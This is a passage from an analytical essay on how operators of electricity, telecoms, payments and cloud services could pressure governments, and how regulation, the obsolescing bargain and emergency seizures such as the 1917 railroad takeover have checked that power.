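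Regulators have begun to make it cheaper to switch cloud providers. In March 2026 the CMA accepted voluntary commitments from AWS and Microsoft instead of opening a formal investigation into their cloud businesses. By October both companies had dropped their fees for customers who move their data to another provider and had begun to link their data centres directly to rivals', starting with Google's (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*). The CMA still wants it to be easier for customers to manage logins across clouds. In November it asked developers for evidence on this and on Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software on many machines (CMA, 2026, *Business software and cloud services*).

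Lower fees will help a customer who has a year to move, but they will do little if the provider stops service tomorrow, unless the customer has already taken advantage of them to set up a working copy elsewhere.

### Why backups fail together

Substitutes can offer less protection than they appear to if several of them depend on the same thing. Suppose a shop can take payment by card, through a bank's app or with a text-message service, and each is down one day in a hundred. If the failures were independent, all three would be down together only one day in a million. But if all three use the same telecommunications network, and it fails one day in a thousand, the shop will lose all three at least a thousand times as often as that.

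Electronic payments depend on telecommunications, which depend on electricity, so a long blackout disables them in stages. Card terminals and cash machines without their own batteries stop at once. Mobile masts stop working over the next few hours, which disables the terminals that still had some charge. After that, people have only the cash they already hold, and filling stations may be unable to sell them fuel because the pumps are electric. Generators need fuel too, so backup power that was expected to last for days may depend on a delivery that nobody can order or pay for.

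Recovery can depend on the failed service as well. Rogers' technicians normally controlled their equipment through the network that had crashed, so the company had to send people to the routers. Staff could not call each other on the Rogers network, so the company had to send them rival carriers' SIM cards. Rogers has since built a separate network for managing its equipment and bought backup connections from other suppliers. It also decided to give mobile and fixed services separate core networks, but had not finished that work when Xona Partners reported.

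These links both strengthen and weaken an operator's threat. A power company that cut supply could do far more damage than what customers pay for electricity, because it would also cut off phones and payments. But it would turn banks and phone companies against it, along with its own customers, and might have trouble reaching its own staff.

### The first days and later years

Electricity is the hardest of the four services to replace in the first days of an outage. Cloud computing is almost as hard to replace for customers who have no working copy of their systems elsewhere. The ranking changes over several years, because governments and customers have time to build alternatives.

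| Service | Substitutes and backups in the first days | Substitutes over several years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Weak: generators and batteries cover essential uses for hours or a few days | Better: more links to other grids, local generation and storage, but most users still need the same local wires |
| Telecommunications | Fair where rival networks exist, weak where there is one carrier | Strong in cities, weaker in remote places |
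| Payments | Fair while people have cash, then weak unless another network is ready | Strong within a country, weaker across borders |
| Cloud computing | Weak without a working copy outside the provider | Fair: customers can move, but few have done so |

These ratings are judgements based on a few cases, nearly all in rich countries. A poor country with one power station and no grid connection to a neighbouring country could be much worse off than Spain in the first days, and might still be in the same position ten years later.

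Substitutes and backups do not improve automatically over time. Customers rarely pay for a second supplier that they hope never to use, and a spare network also benefits people who did not pay for it. Russia's card system exists because the state ordered it. Leaving a cloud provider became cheaper for British customers after their regulator had spent years investigating the market, and Europe replaced most of its Russian gas only after Russia had used gas supplies to apply political pressure.

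Governments often start building substitutes after a first scare. An operator that wants political concessions can use a small cut-off to show that it is serious, but the government then learns what it needs to replace. Visa and Mastercard were not bargaining with Russia when they stopped serving a few of its banks in 2014, but Russia responded by building its own system for domestic card payments. By the time the two companies withdrew completely in 2022, Russian shops could accept Russian cards without them.

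## What operators need from the state and from their own staff

A government that cannot quickly replace a service may still have power over the company that runs it, because the company depends on the government too. An operator needs permission to trade, somewhere to put its cables, customers who have to pay, banks, fuel, spare parts and staff who turn up for work. It also depends on the government not imprisoning its managers.

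The speeds in this table are rough judgements, and they vary a lot with a country's law.

| What the operator needs | Who can withdraw it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| A licence or concession | The ministry or regulator that granted it | Days under emergency law, otherwise months or years of hearings and appeals |
| Rights of way or radio spectrum | Councils, landowners, the spectrum authority | Days for new works, much longer for cables already in the ground |
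| Contracts that courts will enforce | Courts and the legislature | Months, though customers may stop paying sooner |
| Bank accounts | Banks, on the order of a court or ministry | Hours to days |
| Fuel and spare parts | Suppliers, customs officers, foreign governments | Days or weeks for fuel, often months for parts |
| Staff who follow orders | The staff themselves | Hours |
| Managers at liberty | Police and courts | Hours, unless the managers live abroad |

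Some of these measures are of little use to a government that fears a blackout. Cutting off a power station's fuel would cause the outage that the operator had threatened, and revoking its licence does not keep electricity flowing unless someone else is ready to run the plant. Acting against the owners and managers makes more sense. If the finance ministry freezes the owners' accounts or the police arrest a director, the plant can keep running as long as the staff keep working. A director who expects to be arrested on the first day of a shutdown also has to weigh prison against a concession that would mostly benefit shareholders.

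### The obsolescing bargain

An operator becomes more exposed to government pressure once it has built something. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies and the countries that host them. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) summarises his argument. Before it invests, a company can go elsewhere, so a country that wants its money or expertise has to offer good terms. Once the company has assets in the country, the government can use them as leverage. It may raise taxes, add conditions or take the assets outright.

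Suppose a power plant costs $1 billion to build and would fetch only $50 million if its owner dismantled and sold it. Investors want 10% a year on their money, and fuel, staff and repairs cost $60 million a year. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the plant never wears out.

Revenue needed to build the plant = $60 million + 10% of $1 billion = $160 million a year

Revenue needed to keep it running = $60 million + 10% of $50 million = $65 million a year

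Before construction, the company can turn down any contract worth less than $160 million a year. After construction, it is better off accepting $66 million a year than selling the plant for scrap. The government can therefore take almost $95 million a year from the owner, through lower tariffs or higher taxes, and still get the plant's electricity.

In this example, the main risk to an owner who threatens a shutdown is that the government could retaliate after the plant restarts. The owner could then lose the entire $95 million a year, which is worth $950 million to an investor who wants a 10% return. Stopping the plant for a week would cost the owner only about $3 million in sales, which is not much of a deterrent.

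Borrowing to build the plant would not protect a utility from low prices. Spiller and Tommasi (2004), in *The Institutions of Regulation*, point out that if low prices bankrupt the company, its lenders take over the assets, and they too would rather run them than scrap them. Politicians can gain support by keeping prices low because nearly every voter pays an electricity bill, usually to one of very few local suppliers. A steel mill is just as hard to move, but few voters pay attention to the price of steel.

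The owner can respond by investing less. Spiller and Tommasi expect a utility in this position to keep maintenance to a minimum and build only what will pay for itself quickly. Service then gets worse over several years. This decline gives the operator some leverage, but it is too slow to back an ultimatum, and the obvious remedy would be a better tariff.

Sometimes the owner leaves. Azurix, a water company, paid almost $440 million in 1999 to run a large concession in the Argentine province of Buenos Aires. It accused the provincial government of breaking written promises, including some about tariffs. In October 2001 it announced that it would stop operating in 90 days, and it took its claim to international arbitration. In the simple model, Azurix should have stayed as long as its revenue covered its running costs. Perhaps revenue no longer covered them, or perhaps the company expected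 to get more from arbitration than from its customers. The province had those 90 days to find a replacement, and the pipes stayed in place.

Vernon's model works less well outside mining and oil. Eden and colleagues report that most later case studies found that companies kept their bargaining power. Foreign carmakers in Mexico even gained power after they arrived, because they built relationships with local suppliers and distributors and the government still wanted their new technology. Allies can help in mining as well. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had cultivated allies in Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got nothing.

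A water or power company is more like a copper mine than a car factory because it can't move its pipes or wires. Telephone and cloud companies are less exposed if customers depend on them for new technology as well as existing equipment. Foreign investors also have more legal protection than they did in Vernon's time. Sauvant and Wells (2021) argue in *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* that, because of investment treaties, governments can no longer easily renegotiate natural resource contracts that have become too profitable for the investor. But arbitrators usually award money, often years later, so the prospect of an award would not stop a government from taking over a power station during an emergency.

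### Why investors want protection from the state

Investors who expect a government to exploit them once they have built may not build at all. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telephone companies in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They concluded that long-term investment does not take place unless the government can credibly commit to treating investors fairly. Many kinds of regulation worked well enough as long as something restrained arbitrary decisions by officials. They thought public ownership might be the only feasible option in some countries.

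Governments have limited their own discretion over utilities in different ways. Jamaica regulated its telephone company through a detailed licence, as Spiller describes in *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization*. In principle, the government could not change the licence without the company's consent, and the courts could enforce it like a private contract. Chile applied new electricity rules to its state-owned companies before selling them, so investors could see how the regulators behaved. Argentina, by contrast, kept wide discretion over its telephone network when it sold it, and only three outside investors wanted to take over the companies.

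*Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994) reports that investment jumped in Britain although the constitution gave investors no protection from government discretion.

This research suggests that utilities don't naturally control the state, since their investors worry so much about what the state will do to them. But the protections investors obtain also weaken the state's control over the companies. A court that can stop a minister from cutting tariffs before an election might also delay a minister who wants to punish a company for threatening a blackout. The cases differ because a licence typically protects a company that keeps to its terms, and a company that shut down its network to get an official sacked would probably have broken them.

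The findings also give some reason to doubt that poor countries are the most likely to give in to an operator's threats. Spiller notes that courts in developing countries may largely defer to the executive. A government with few engineers may therefore find it easier than a rich democracy to confiscate a utility's property or jail its managers. Those powers would make a threat riskier for the operator, but they would not help the government restart a power station.

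### Who reopened contracts in Latin America

Operators can exploit governments too. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch 2004) uses data on more than 1,000 concessions in Latin America and the Caribbean from 1985 to 2000. A concession gives a private firm the right to run a service for a fixed period and collect the revenue, while the government usually still owns the assets. Guasch counted a contract as renegotiated if the parties made a significant change that the contract had not provided for, so scheduled tariff reviews did not count.

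The parties renegotiated 30% of all the contracts. Excluding telecommunications, where most companies had been sold outright, the rate was 41.5%. It was about 10% in electricity, 55% in transport and 74% in water and sanitation. Renegotiation came an average of 2.2 years after the award, although the contracts were supposed to last 15 to 30 years.

Operators asked for 61% of the renegotiations, governments for 26%, and the two jointly for the rest, whereas Vernon's model suggests that governments would ask for most of them. The results usually favored operators. Tariffs rose in 62% of the renegotiated contracts and fell in 19%, and 69% of the contracts gave operators more time to make promised investments.

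One likely reason is that firms bid too low to win, then asked for better terms once their rivals had gone. Outside telecommunications, the parties renegotiated 46% of contracts awarded by competitive bidding, but only 8% of those negotiated directly with one firm. Guasch suggests that firms in direct negotiations had already got what they wanted. He attributes the low rate in electricity partly to competition, because a government with other suppliers had less to fear from an operator's threat to abandon its concession. Regulation also seems to have mattered, since the rate was 17% where a regulatory agency existed and 61% where none did.

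An operator may ask to renegotiate for good reason rather than to exploit the other side, for example because a currency has collapsed or a new mayor has refused a tariff increase that the previous one had promised. Governments that reopened contracts also had mixed motives. Some complained that the operator had broken its promises, while others had an election coming.

The Latin American evidence shows that operators can use the threat of leaving to improve their terms, especially when a government has no other supplier. It does not show that they gained political power, because the concessions they won concerned tariffs, investment and other terms of the service. But Guasch counted changes to contracts, so any political favours that operators demanded and received might not appear in his data.

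### Operators with assets abroad

A government has less power over an operator when its police cannot reach the operator's equipment. A cloud provider may serve a country from data centres elsewhere. Even if it has one in the country, the engineers and software that keep it running may be abroad, and the company might be able to lock out local staff remotely. A card network needs even less in the country, because shops own or rent the terminals and local banks hold the accounts. A satellite internet company may have little there apart from its customers' dishes and a few ground stations.

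Operators still need permission to operate and a way to collect payment, and a satellite company also needs radio spectrum. But if the government withdraws any of these, it loses the service it was trying to keep. It has more leverage while the operator still wants to do business in the country. Russia had this leverage when it got Visa and Mastercard to process domestic payments through the Russian system.

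Leaving one country may also cost such an operator very little. A satellite company that earns 1% of its revenue in a country can give up that business and use the same satellites to serve everyone else. Liu and Yang's assumption that a seller gives up little by withholding its product is much more realistic for a global cloud or satellite company than for a local utility. Other customers might look for alternatives after seeing one country cut off, but they would take time to leave.

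The company still depends on its home government, which can fine it, arrest its managers or order it to stop serving a foreign customer. In 1981 Vernon asked how states would deal with so many of their enterprises being "conduits through which other sovereigns exert their influence" (quoted in Eden 2000, *The realist adjusts the sails*). If Russia had made a concession in 2014 to get Visa and Mastercard to serve its sanctioned banks again, it would have been giving in to Washington, not the card companies. Ukraine's wartime reliance on the satellite network Starlink is a harder case, because the network's foreign owner might act on his own judgement.

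### Owners and the workers at the switches

Owners have the legal right to give orders, but workers operate the equipment. An owner who threatens to cut off a city therefore needs staff who will shut off the supply and then refuse to help the government restore it. Getting them to refuse is probably harder. Suppose 200 people know how to restart a grid and the government needs any 20 of them. A few loyal employees might be enough to shut the grid down, but the owner can keep it down only if at least 181 of the 200 refuse to help.

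Many of the operator's staff would have reasons to help the government take over. They and their families live with the blackout, the government can offer to pay their wages, and they may face prosecution for a demand that would benefit only the owner. With their help, the government could take over in hours instead of weeks. The owner has the best chance of resisting if only a few people understand the system, particularly if those people live in another country.

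Workers can also stop a service against the owner's wishes. The power workers who supported the 1974 strike in Ulster, for example, did not own the power stations. Workers have no billion-dollar plant to lose, so the obsolescing bargain does not restrain them as it does an owner. The government can dismiss or imprison them, but it would need them to run the plant.

Strikers have to organise, whereas an owner can make a threat alone. Strikers also lose wages every day, and those who care about their pay but not about the political demand may return to work. If they stay united over politics, they could be more dangerous to a government than their employer is, because they control both the shutdown and most of the expertise needed for a takeover. If a service ran without human staff, its owner would not have to persuade workers to support a threat, and the government would have no existing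 staff to hire for a takeover.

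## How regulation turned private monopolies into supervised services

Governments may arrest a company's directors or freeze its accounts in a crisis, but they ordinarily control utilities through standing rules about whom the utilities must serve, what they may charge and when they may stop service. In the United States, much of the law behind these rules goes back to a dispute over grain storage in Chicago.

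### The Chicago grain elevators

By the 1870s Chicago was the largest grain market in the world. Grain from seven or eight western states arrived by rail and water, and most of it continued east by ship. In between it passed through elevators, huge warehouses where steam-powered machinery lifted the grain into bins. According to the majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), about thirty people owned the city's fourteen elevators in 1874, but nine firms controlled them and agreed on a common price list each year.

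By 1868, Munn & Scott and four other firms dominated the grain elevator business through a pool in which each owned part of the others (American Heritage, 1964). Elevator firms mixed different owners' grain together and gave each owner a receipt, which merchants treated almost like a banknote. Some firms issued receipts for grain that did not exist. They and their allies also spread rumours that stored grain was spoiling, to get its owners to sell cheaply.

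Chicago's merchants first tried to police the grain elevators themselves. Starting in 1857, they proposed independent inspections through their Board of Trade, but the elevator firms were also members and weakened each proposal. Ira Munn, of the elevator firm Munn & Scott, was the board's president in 1860. When the *Chicago Tribune* suggested that the board had shelved a report on fraud to protect elevator owners, Munn & Scott got the paper's reporters expelled from board meetings.

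In 1870 the merchants asked the state to intervene. Farmers, who wanted lower charges for storage and rail transport, joined them, and in 1871 the legislature passed a warehouse law. An elevator firm in Chicago now needed a licence, which a court could revoke, and had to post a $10,000 bond to guarantee good conduct. It had to publish its prices and offer them to everyone. It could charge at most two cents a bushel for the first 30 days, the amount Munn & Scott had been charging for the first 20.

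Munn & Scott refused to take out a licence or lower its prices, and a court fined it $100 in 1872. In the same year an employee revealed that the firm had built false floors near the tops of several bins and covered them with grain to fool inspectors. It had issued receipts for 300,000 more bushels than it held. The firm went bankrupt after a failed attempt to corner the wheat market, and the company that bought its elevators took the case to the Supreme Court.

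### The court's decision and the dissent

The court upheld the law by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Morrison Waite relied on Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, who had written that the owner of a public ferry, or of the only wharf in a port, could charge no more than a reasonable price. Hale considered such property "affected with a public interest" and no longer purely private. Waite thought the same was true of the elevators, because their owners could collect a toll on nearly all the grain going east. He also held that the legislature could decide what price was reasonable, and that people who thought it had abused this power should vote against it instead of going to court.

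Justice Stephen Field objected that the owners had built the grain elevators with their own money on leased land and had received no privilege from the state. He argued that if the public's interest in a business alone justified price control, the legislature could set the rent of every house, since people need homes more than they need grain storage. He also thought that an owner who could not decide what to charge had lost most of the benefit of owning property.

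Field accepted safety rules, as well as price control where the government had granted the owner a special privilege, such as a monopoly or a stand on a public street. Even his narrower rule would cover most electricity companies, because they run wires along public streets and often hold exclusive franchises. His disagreement with Waite matters more for cloud computing companies, which may not need a franchise.

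Under Waite's ruling, owners could escape regulation only if they stopped using their property to serve the public. In principle, a grain elevator firm that disliked the price limit could close.

Railroads had already shown how a company might use its freedom to stop service against its regulators. After Wisconsin passed a strict law on railroad charges in 1874, the companies ran dilapidated cars on erratic schedules and blamed the law. According to American Heritage, some railroads fighting such laws predicted that they would abandon service completely. Wisconsin replaced its law with a weaker one in 1876, although lobbying and an economic depression probably contributed as well. The dispute was about the terms of the service, so it is not an example of political power as defined here.

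### From railroads to state commissions

States could not regulate the railroads on their own, because so many journeys crossed state borders. In the *Wabash* case of 1886, the Supreme Court ruled that Illinois could not control a railroad's charges for interstate journeys. Congress responded in 1887 with the Interstate Commerce Act. The act required railroads to keep their charges reasonable and publish them, banned undue preference for particular customers or places, and created a federal commission to enforce these rules. The commission was weak at first, and Congress did not give it clear power to set maximum charges until 1906.

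States could still regulate local businesses. In *Budd v. New York*, the Supreme Court reaffirmed *Munn* when it upheld New York's limit on grain elevator prices, according to Justia's summary of the case.

Electricity companies at first answered mainly to cities. Early power stations could supply only the surrounding neighbourhood, and a company needed a franchise, a fixed-term contract with the city, to put wires in its streets. Alternating current then let companies send power much further from larger and cheaper plants. By 1917 an efficient plant could produce enough for about a third of the average state's population, according to *Capture or contract* (Lyon and Wilson, 2012). One city could hardly supervise a company that supplied dozens of others.

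Massachusetts set up a state commission for electricity in 1887. Wisconsin and New York passed influential laws in 1907, and 22 more states adopted state regulation between 1911 and 1915.

Wisconsin's law shows what these commissions could do. The 1907 act, published by the Wisconsin Legislature, required every utility to provide "reasonably adequate service" at reasonable charges. The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *Mission & History* lists monopoly status and minimum service standards among the law's other main features. The state's utility code, in the Wisconsin Legislature's *Regulation of Public Utilities*, also covers valuing a company's property, setting its accounting rules and auditing its accounts.

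Utilities received permits with no fixed end date. In return, a company that accepted one agreed in advance to let the city buy its plant at a price and on terms set by the commission, a provision still in Wisconsin law. The company also gave up its right to have a jury decide whether the purchase was necessary.

### Why a utility might want regulation

Samuel Insull, the head of Chicago Edison, had proposed a similar bargain in an 1898 speech to other electricity executives. He said that each company should have exclusive control of its territory and that public officials should set its prices at cost plus a reasonable profit (reprinted in Bradley, 2010, *The Insull Speech of 1898*).

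Insull's argument rested on what economists call a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Two electricity companies on the same street need two sets of wires. Insull added that competition frightened investors into charging higher interest, and he said interest was the largest part of the cost of electricity. He expected rival companies to merge eventually, leaving customers to pay for the duplicate equipment.

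Giberson notes in *Samuel Insull's Argument for State Regulation of Monopoly Electric Utilities* that most of Insull's colleagues opposed his plan for state regulation at first, but Insull eventually persuaded them. He also preferred state regulation to city ownership of the power companies, which many reformers wanted.

### How a commission sets prices

The usual method starts with the revenue that the company needs:

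Revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

Depreciation is the yearly charge for equipment wearing out. The rate base is the value of the property the company uses to serve the public, minus past depreciation. The allowed return pays the interest on the company's debts and the profit of its shareholders.

Suppose a company has operating costs of $400 million a year, depreciation of $60 million and taxes of $40 million. Its rate base is $1.5 billion, and the commission allows a return of 8%.

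Revenue = $400 million + $60 million + $40 million + (8% × $1.5 billion) = $620 million

If the company sells 5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the average price is 12.4 cents each. If investors were nervous enough to require a 10% return, the company would need another $30 million and the price would rise to 13 cents, which illustrates Insull's point about interest.

The 8% is not guaranteed. The price the commission sets often stays in force until the company or its customers ask for a change, so investors earn less if costs rise in the meantime and may earn more if costs fall.

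In practice, much of the argument was about the rate base. In *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), the Supreme Court struck down Nebraska's limits on railroad charges and held that a company was entitled to a fair return on the fair value of its property. The ruling departed from Waite's advice to rely on elections and gave investors some of the protection against low prices that they want because of the obsolescing bargain. But judges had to consider several measures of value, including what the property had cost and what it would cost to build now. If the company in the example persuaded a court that its property was worth $3 billion, it could collect another $120 million a year, and the price would rise to 14.8 cents.

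The test was also partly circular, because the amount investors will pay for a utility depends on what it can earn, which depends on the prices the commission is trying to set.

The court gave up this approach in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944). The federal commission had valued the company's interstate gas business at about $34 million, based on what the company had actually spent, while the company claimed $66 million. The court sided with the commission. It held that the method did not matter if the overall result was reasonable, meaning that the company could stay financially sound and attract new capital. Since then, regulators have had much more freedom in how they value a utility, and companies have had fewer chances to overturn a price by disputing one part of the calculation.

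### The fall of Insull and the 1935 Act

State commissions could inspect a local utility, but by the 1920s a holding company in another state often owned it. A holding company exists mainly to own shares in other companies. Insull and his brother Martin ran one of the largest groups, which included Middle West Utilities.

Holding companies let investors control a large business with a small investment. Suppose an electricity company has $100 million of assets, financed half by bonds and half by shares, and that half the shares are enough for control. Control then costs $25 million. If a holding company owns that stake and finances it in the same way, an investor can control both companies for $6.25 million. Adding a second holding company on top reduces the cost to about $1.6 million.

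The same arrangement magnifies losses, because bondholders must be paid first at every level. If the electricity company's assets lose 10% of their value, its shares lose 20%. The first holding company's shares lose 40%, and the second's lose 80%.

Holding companies could also get around price control. A parent might charge its local utility $25 million more than engineering advice was worth. The overcharge would count as an operating cost and, in the earlier example, add half a cent to the price of each kilowatt-hour. A commission could refuse to include it, but only if it could find out what the advice had cost the parent, whose books were often in another state. John Bauer (1935), in *America's Struggle for Electric Power*, attacked the companies for both pyramiding and profiteering.

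Insull was ruined when his main holding companies collapsed in 1932, and many small investors lost their savings. Commonwealth Edison, his Chicago electricity company, survived and kept supplying the city, just as Munn & Scott's elevators had stayed in service after their owners were ruined.

In 1931 Martin Insull debated a professor in a trade journal about whether the government should regulate holding companies at all (*Martin Insull's 1931 PUF article*, Public Utilities Fortnightly). Four years later Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act, which gave federal officials control over the companies' finances and their dealings with subsidiaries, and required most of them to shrink to a single connected system. The industry fought the act with lobbying and lawsuits, and lost. Over the following two decades regulators broke up most of the large groups. Congress repealed the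 act in 2005 and gave other federal officials access to holding companies' books.

These companies supplied most of the country's electricity, yet they could not stop Congress from breaking them up. This is hard to explain if dependence alone gives an operator political power.

### Why a regulated utility has no lawful way to threaten a blackout

By the middle of the twentieth century, American law had largely closed the exit that Waite left open. From 1920 a railroad needed the federal commission's permission to abandon a line. Interstate gas companies came under a similar rule in 1938, and many states applied one to local utilities. Together with the older duties, these rules cover most of the ways in which a company could carry out a threat:

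| What a company might do to a government it opposed | The rule against it |
|---|---|
| Shut down the whole service | It needs permission to abandon service |
| Cut off one ministry or town | It must serve everyone in its territory who pays and follows the rules |
| Let the service deteriorate | It must meet minimum standards |
| Charge an opponent more | It must charge similar customers the same published prices |
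| Hide money to survive a long dispute | Officials can inspect its accounts |

The company can still physically cut the power, but its threat to do so is less believable because it has already accepted a duty to continue supply. Given that duty, the government does not have to pass a new law or show that a shutdown is unfair. A court can order the company to restore supply, and managers who disobey may go to jail. Employees also have a clearer reason to refuse an order they know is unlawful.

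An exclusive territory also gives the operator more to lose. In the example, the company's investors receive $120 million a year under a permit that the state protects from competition. If the commission cut the allowed return by one percentage point, they would lose $15 million a year.

Regulated companies can still lawfully put pressure on officials. A company can say it can't raise money for a new power station unless prices go up, and it may be right. It can cut supply for safety, as PG&E did, and officials may struggle to tell whether it has cut more than it needed to. The duty to continue service also has limits. In 1920 the Supreme Court held that Louisiana could not force a lumber company to keep running a railroad at a loss. An owner who is really losing money can therefore leave eventually, but the process gives the state time to find a replacement.

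Cloud providers generally have no duty to serve comparable to a utility's, and their contracts may let them suspend a customer. Commissions also have few engineers who could restart a network, so they rely on the company, or on someone else, to carry out their orders.

### Did regulation lower prices?

All this assumes that regulators really controlled utilities. The economists Stigler and Friedland questioned this in their 1962 paper *What Can Regulators Regulate*. They compared electricity prices in American states with and without state regulation, since about a third of states still had none in the early 1920s. After allowing for differences in income, urbanisation, fuel prices and the supply of cheap hydroelectric power, they found that prices in the two groups differed by less than 5%, and the difference was statistically weak. They suggested that even a monopolist had little freedom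 over prices because customers and capital could move easily.

The result was partly a mistake, as Sam Peltzman explains in an essay for Chicago Booth Review (1993). The data marked regulated states with a 10 instead of a 1, which made the effect of regulation look about ten times smaller. A second error, involving logarithms, reduced the estimate further. The corrected figures imply that regulation cut prices by about a quarter and raised output by more than half.

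The results are still statistically weak. The data are compatible with regulation having had a large effect or none.

In 1978, Gregg Jarrell pointed out another problem with the comparison. Companies in the "unregulated" states still had franchise contracts with cities. The study therefore compared state commissions with city contracts, so it could not show what an unsupervised utility would have charged.

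Jarrell found that states that adopted regulation early had lower electricity prices beforehand than other states, and that their prices then fell more slowly. He concluded that the industry had captured its regulators, meaning that they had come to serve the firms they regulated instead of the public.

Stigler's 1971 explanation was that politicians can grant favours, such as higher prices or protection from rivals, and that groups compete for these with votes, donations and jobs. Producers tend to win because a utility has a great deal of money at stake in a price decision and can pay experts to argue its case, while each customer stands to lose only a few dollars and has little reason to follow the proceedings.

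In later versions of the theory, including Peltzman's, customers and other groups also have some influence, and Stigler came to accept this. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that his evidence did not rule out the older view that regulation served the public.

### Did utilities want regulation in order to escape control?

Insull's speech makes it hard to believe that angry customers simply imposed regulation on unwilling companies. *The Origins of Political Electricity* (Bradley, 1996) attributes regulation to opportunism by businesses and politicians rather than market failure. In Wisconsin, utility executives came to support state regulation because they feared cities would treat them worse, according to the Wisconsin Court System's *Articles on Wisconsin legal history*.

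The companies may have had good reason for that fear. City officials sometimes threatened to let in a competitor unless a company paid them a bribe, and in many states cities could set prices too low for a company to recover its investment. On this view, a state commission was better for both sides, because investors would accept supervision in return for protection from local politicians, and customers would benefit from the new power stations that investors financed. Two studies of when states adopted regulation offer some support. One found that states short of generating capacity tended to adopt it earlier, which suggests that they wanted new investment. The other found that states with more capacity per person tended to adopt it earlier, which suggests that they wanted to protect what companies had already built.

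Lyon and Wilson tried to distinguish capture from a better contract by looking at investment, since either could raise prices. A captured regulator would let a monopoly sell less electricity at a higher price, so the company would need fewer power stations, while a better contract should lead investors to build more. In census data from 1902 to 1937, the move to state regulation coincided with a substantial fall in private companies' propensity to invest, which supports capture.

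The data cover whole states at five-year intervals, so they cannot show why any particular company built less. Mergers and connections between towns may also have reduced the need for spare plants in ways the study did not fully account for. Still, the finding is evidence against the view that state regulation worked mainly by encouraging investment.

Stigler and Friedland's study is less of a problem for the claim that regulation restrains threats to withdraw service, because it measured what people paid for electricity. It provides very little evidence about whether a company could turn off the power to change a government's policy. Ganesh Sitaraman, who wants to extend utility law to AI, lists continuity of service, universal access and equal treatment among that law's traditional aims, alongside fair prices, in *AI as a Public Utility* (2026). A utility could overcharge its customers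 for decades and still have to supply all of them.

It also doesn't matter much who asked for regulation. Insull wanted a protected monopoly, but a company that has one depends on the officials who protect it. That dependence gives the stronger side more to lose, which is Emerson's remedy.

Capture could undermine this control if regulators also stopped enforcing the duty to serve, for example by overlooking poor maintenance or approving a questionable safety shutdown. Recent bribery cases show that utilities can still corrupt the officials who oversee them. But Stigler's own reasoning suggests that capture is least likely to protect a company that uses a blackout as a threat. Customers may ignore a depreciation dispute that costs them a few dollars a year, but a blackout would give all of them, including factories and banks with their own lobbyists, a strong reason to demand that officials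 act.

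## Government seizure of railroads, telegraphs and industry in emergencies

If a utility's managers defied a court order to restore supply, the government could try to run the service itself. American presidents have taken over railroads, telegraph lines, coal mines, a mail-order retailer and, for eight weeks in 1952, most of the country's steel mills.

Seizure is temporary government control of a private business. Suppose a company owns a power station. Under ordinary regulation, the company runs it according to standing rules. Under a compulsory order, the company still runs it but must do something specific, such as keep a particular unit open until spring. Under seizure, the managers take orders from a government official, but the company still owns the station and can expect to regain control of it. Under nationalisation, the state becomes the owner.

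### What changes when the government takes over

Daily operations may change very little when a government seizes an industry. On 26 December 1917, President Woodrow Wilson (1917) announced that he would take control of the country's railroads at noon two days later and appointed William McAdoo to run them as director general. Boards of directors, managers and employees were to carry on in their companies' names unless McAdoo told them otherwise. Shareholders could still receive their regular dividends. The railroads had more than two million workers, according to *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads*, and McAdoo had no other workforce to replace them.

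McAdoo's orders now took priority over those of the companies and their regulators. In March 1918 Congress made it a crime to knowingly interfere with federal control. Each act could bring a separate penalty of a $5,000 fine and, for individuals, two years in prison.

During the Civil War, the Railroad and Telegraph Act of 1862, whose text appears in the U.S. Army's *General Orders, No. 10*, allowed the president to place the staff of a seized line under military control. In areas of rebellion, a court martial could impose the death penalty for trying to damage a line or resist the government's use of it.

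### American seizures from 1862 to 1952

Most of the dates and legal grounds below come from lists that Justice Felix Frankfurter attached to his opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's steel seizure case.

| What the government took | Legal basis | Trigger | Duration and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph lines and railroads in the Civil War | Railroad and Telegraph Act, January 1862 | The army's need for secure messages and fast troop movements | Telegraphs from February 1862 and railroads from May 1862 to August 1865; the powers were to last only as long as the rebellion required |
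| Railroads in the First World War | Army Appropriations Act, August 1916 | Congestion, lack of capital and a strike threat | 28 December 1917 to 1 March 1920, when owners regained control under a new law |
| Telegraph and telephone systems | Joint resolution of Congress, July 1918 | War needs and a labour dispute in the telegraph industry | 31 July 1918 to 31 July 1919, after Congress repealed the resolution |
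| Factories, mines and other businesses in the Second World War | Several laws and the president's claimed war powers, then the War Labor Disputes Act of June 1943 | Mostly strikes | Varied; authority under the 1943 act to run seized plants ended on 30 June 1947 |
| Steel mills in the Korean War | The president's claimed constitutional powers | A strike due on 9 April 1952 | 8 April to 2 June 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled against the president |

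Cunningham (1929), in *Transportation*, explains that railroad owners were cooperating with the government in 1917 and had already begun to run their lines as one system to help the war effort. But they could not raise enough money for new equipment or find enough workers, and they worried that running the lines together broke antitrust law. Their employees were threatening to strike for higher pay, and traffic was backing up on the lines to the Atlantic ports.

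Federal control relieved the congestion within a few months, and the railroads carried more in 1918 than in any previous year. The government could lend the railroads money, raise wages and charges, and refuse unimportant freight, while the companies had been short of money and unsure how far they could legally cooperate. The improvement therefore doesn't show that officials were better at running trains.

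The U.S. Congress (1918) set the terms for paying the owners in the Federal Control Act that March. A railroad could receive up to its average yearly operating income for the three years to June 1917. If a railroad was paid $10 million a year on this basis and earned $14 million under federal control, the government would keep the extra $4 million. If it earned only $3 million, the government would have to make up the other $7 million. The government also promised to return the property in about as good repair as it had found it.

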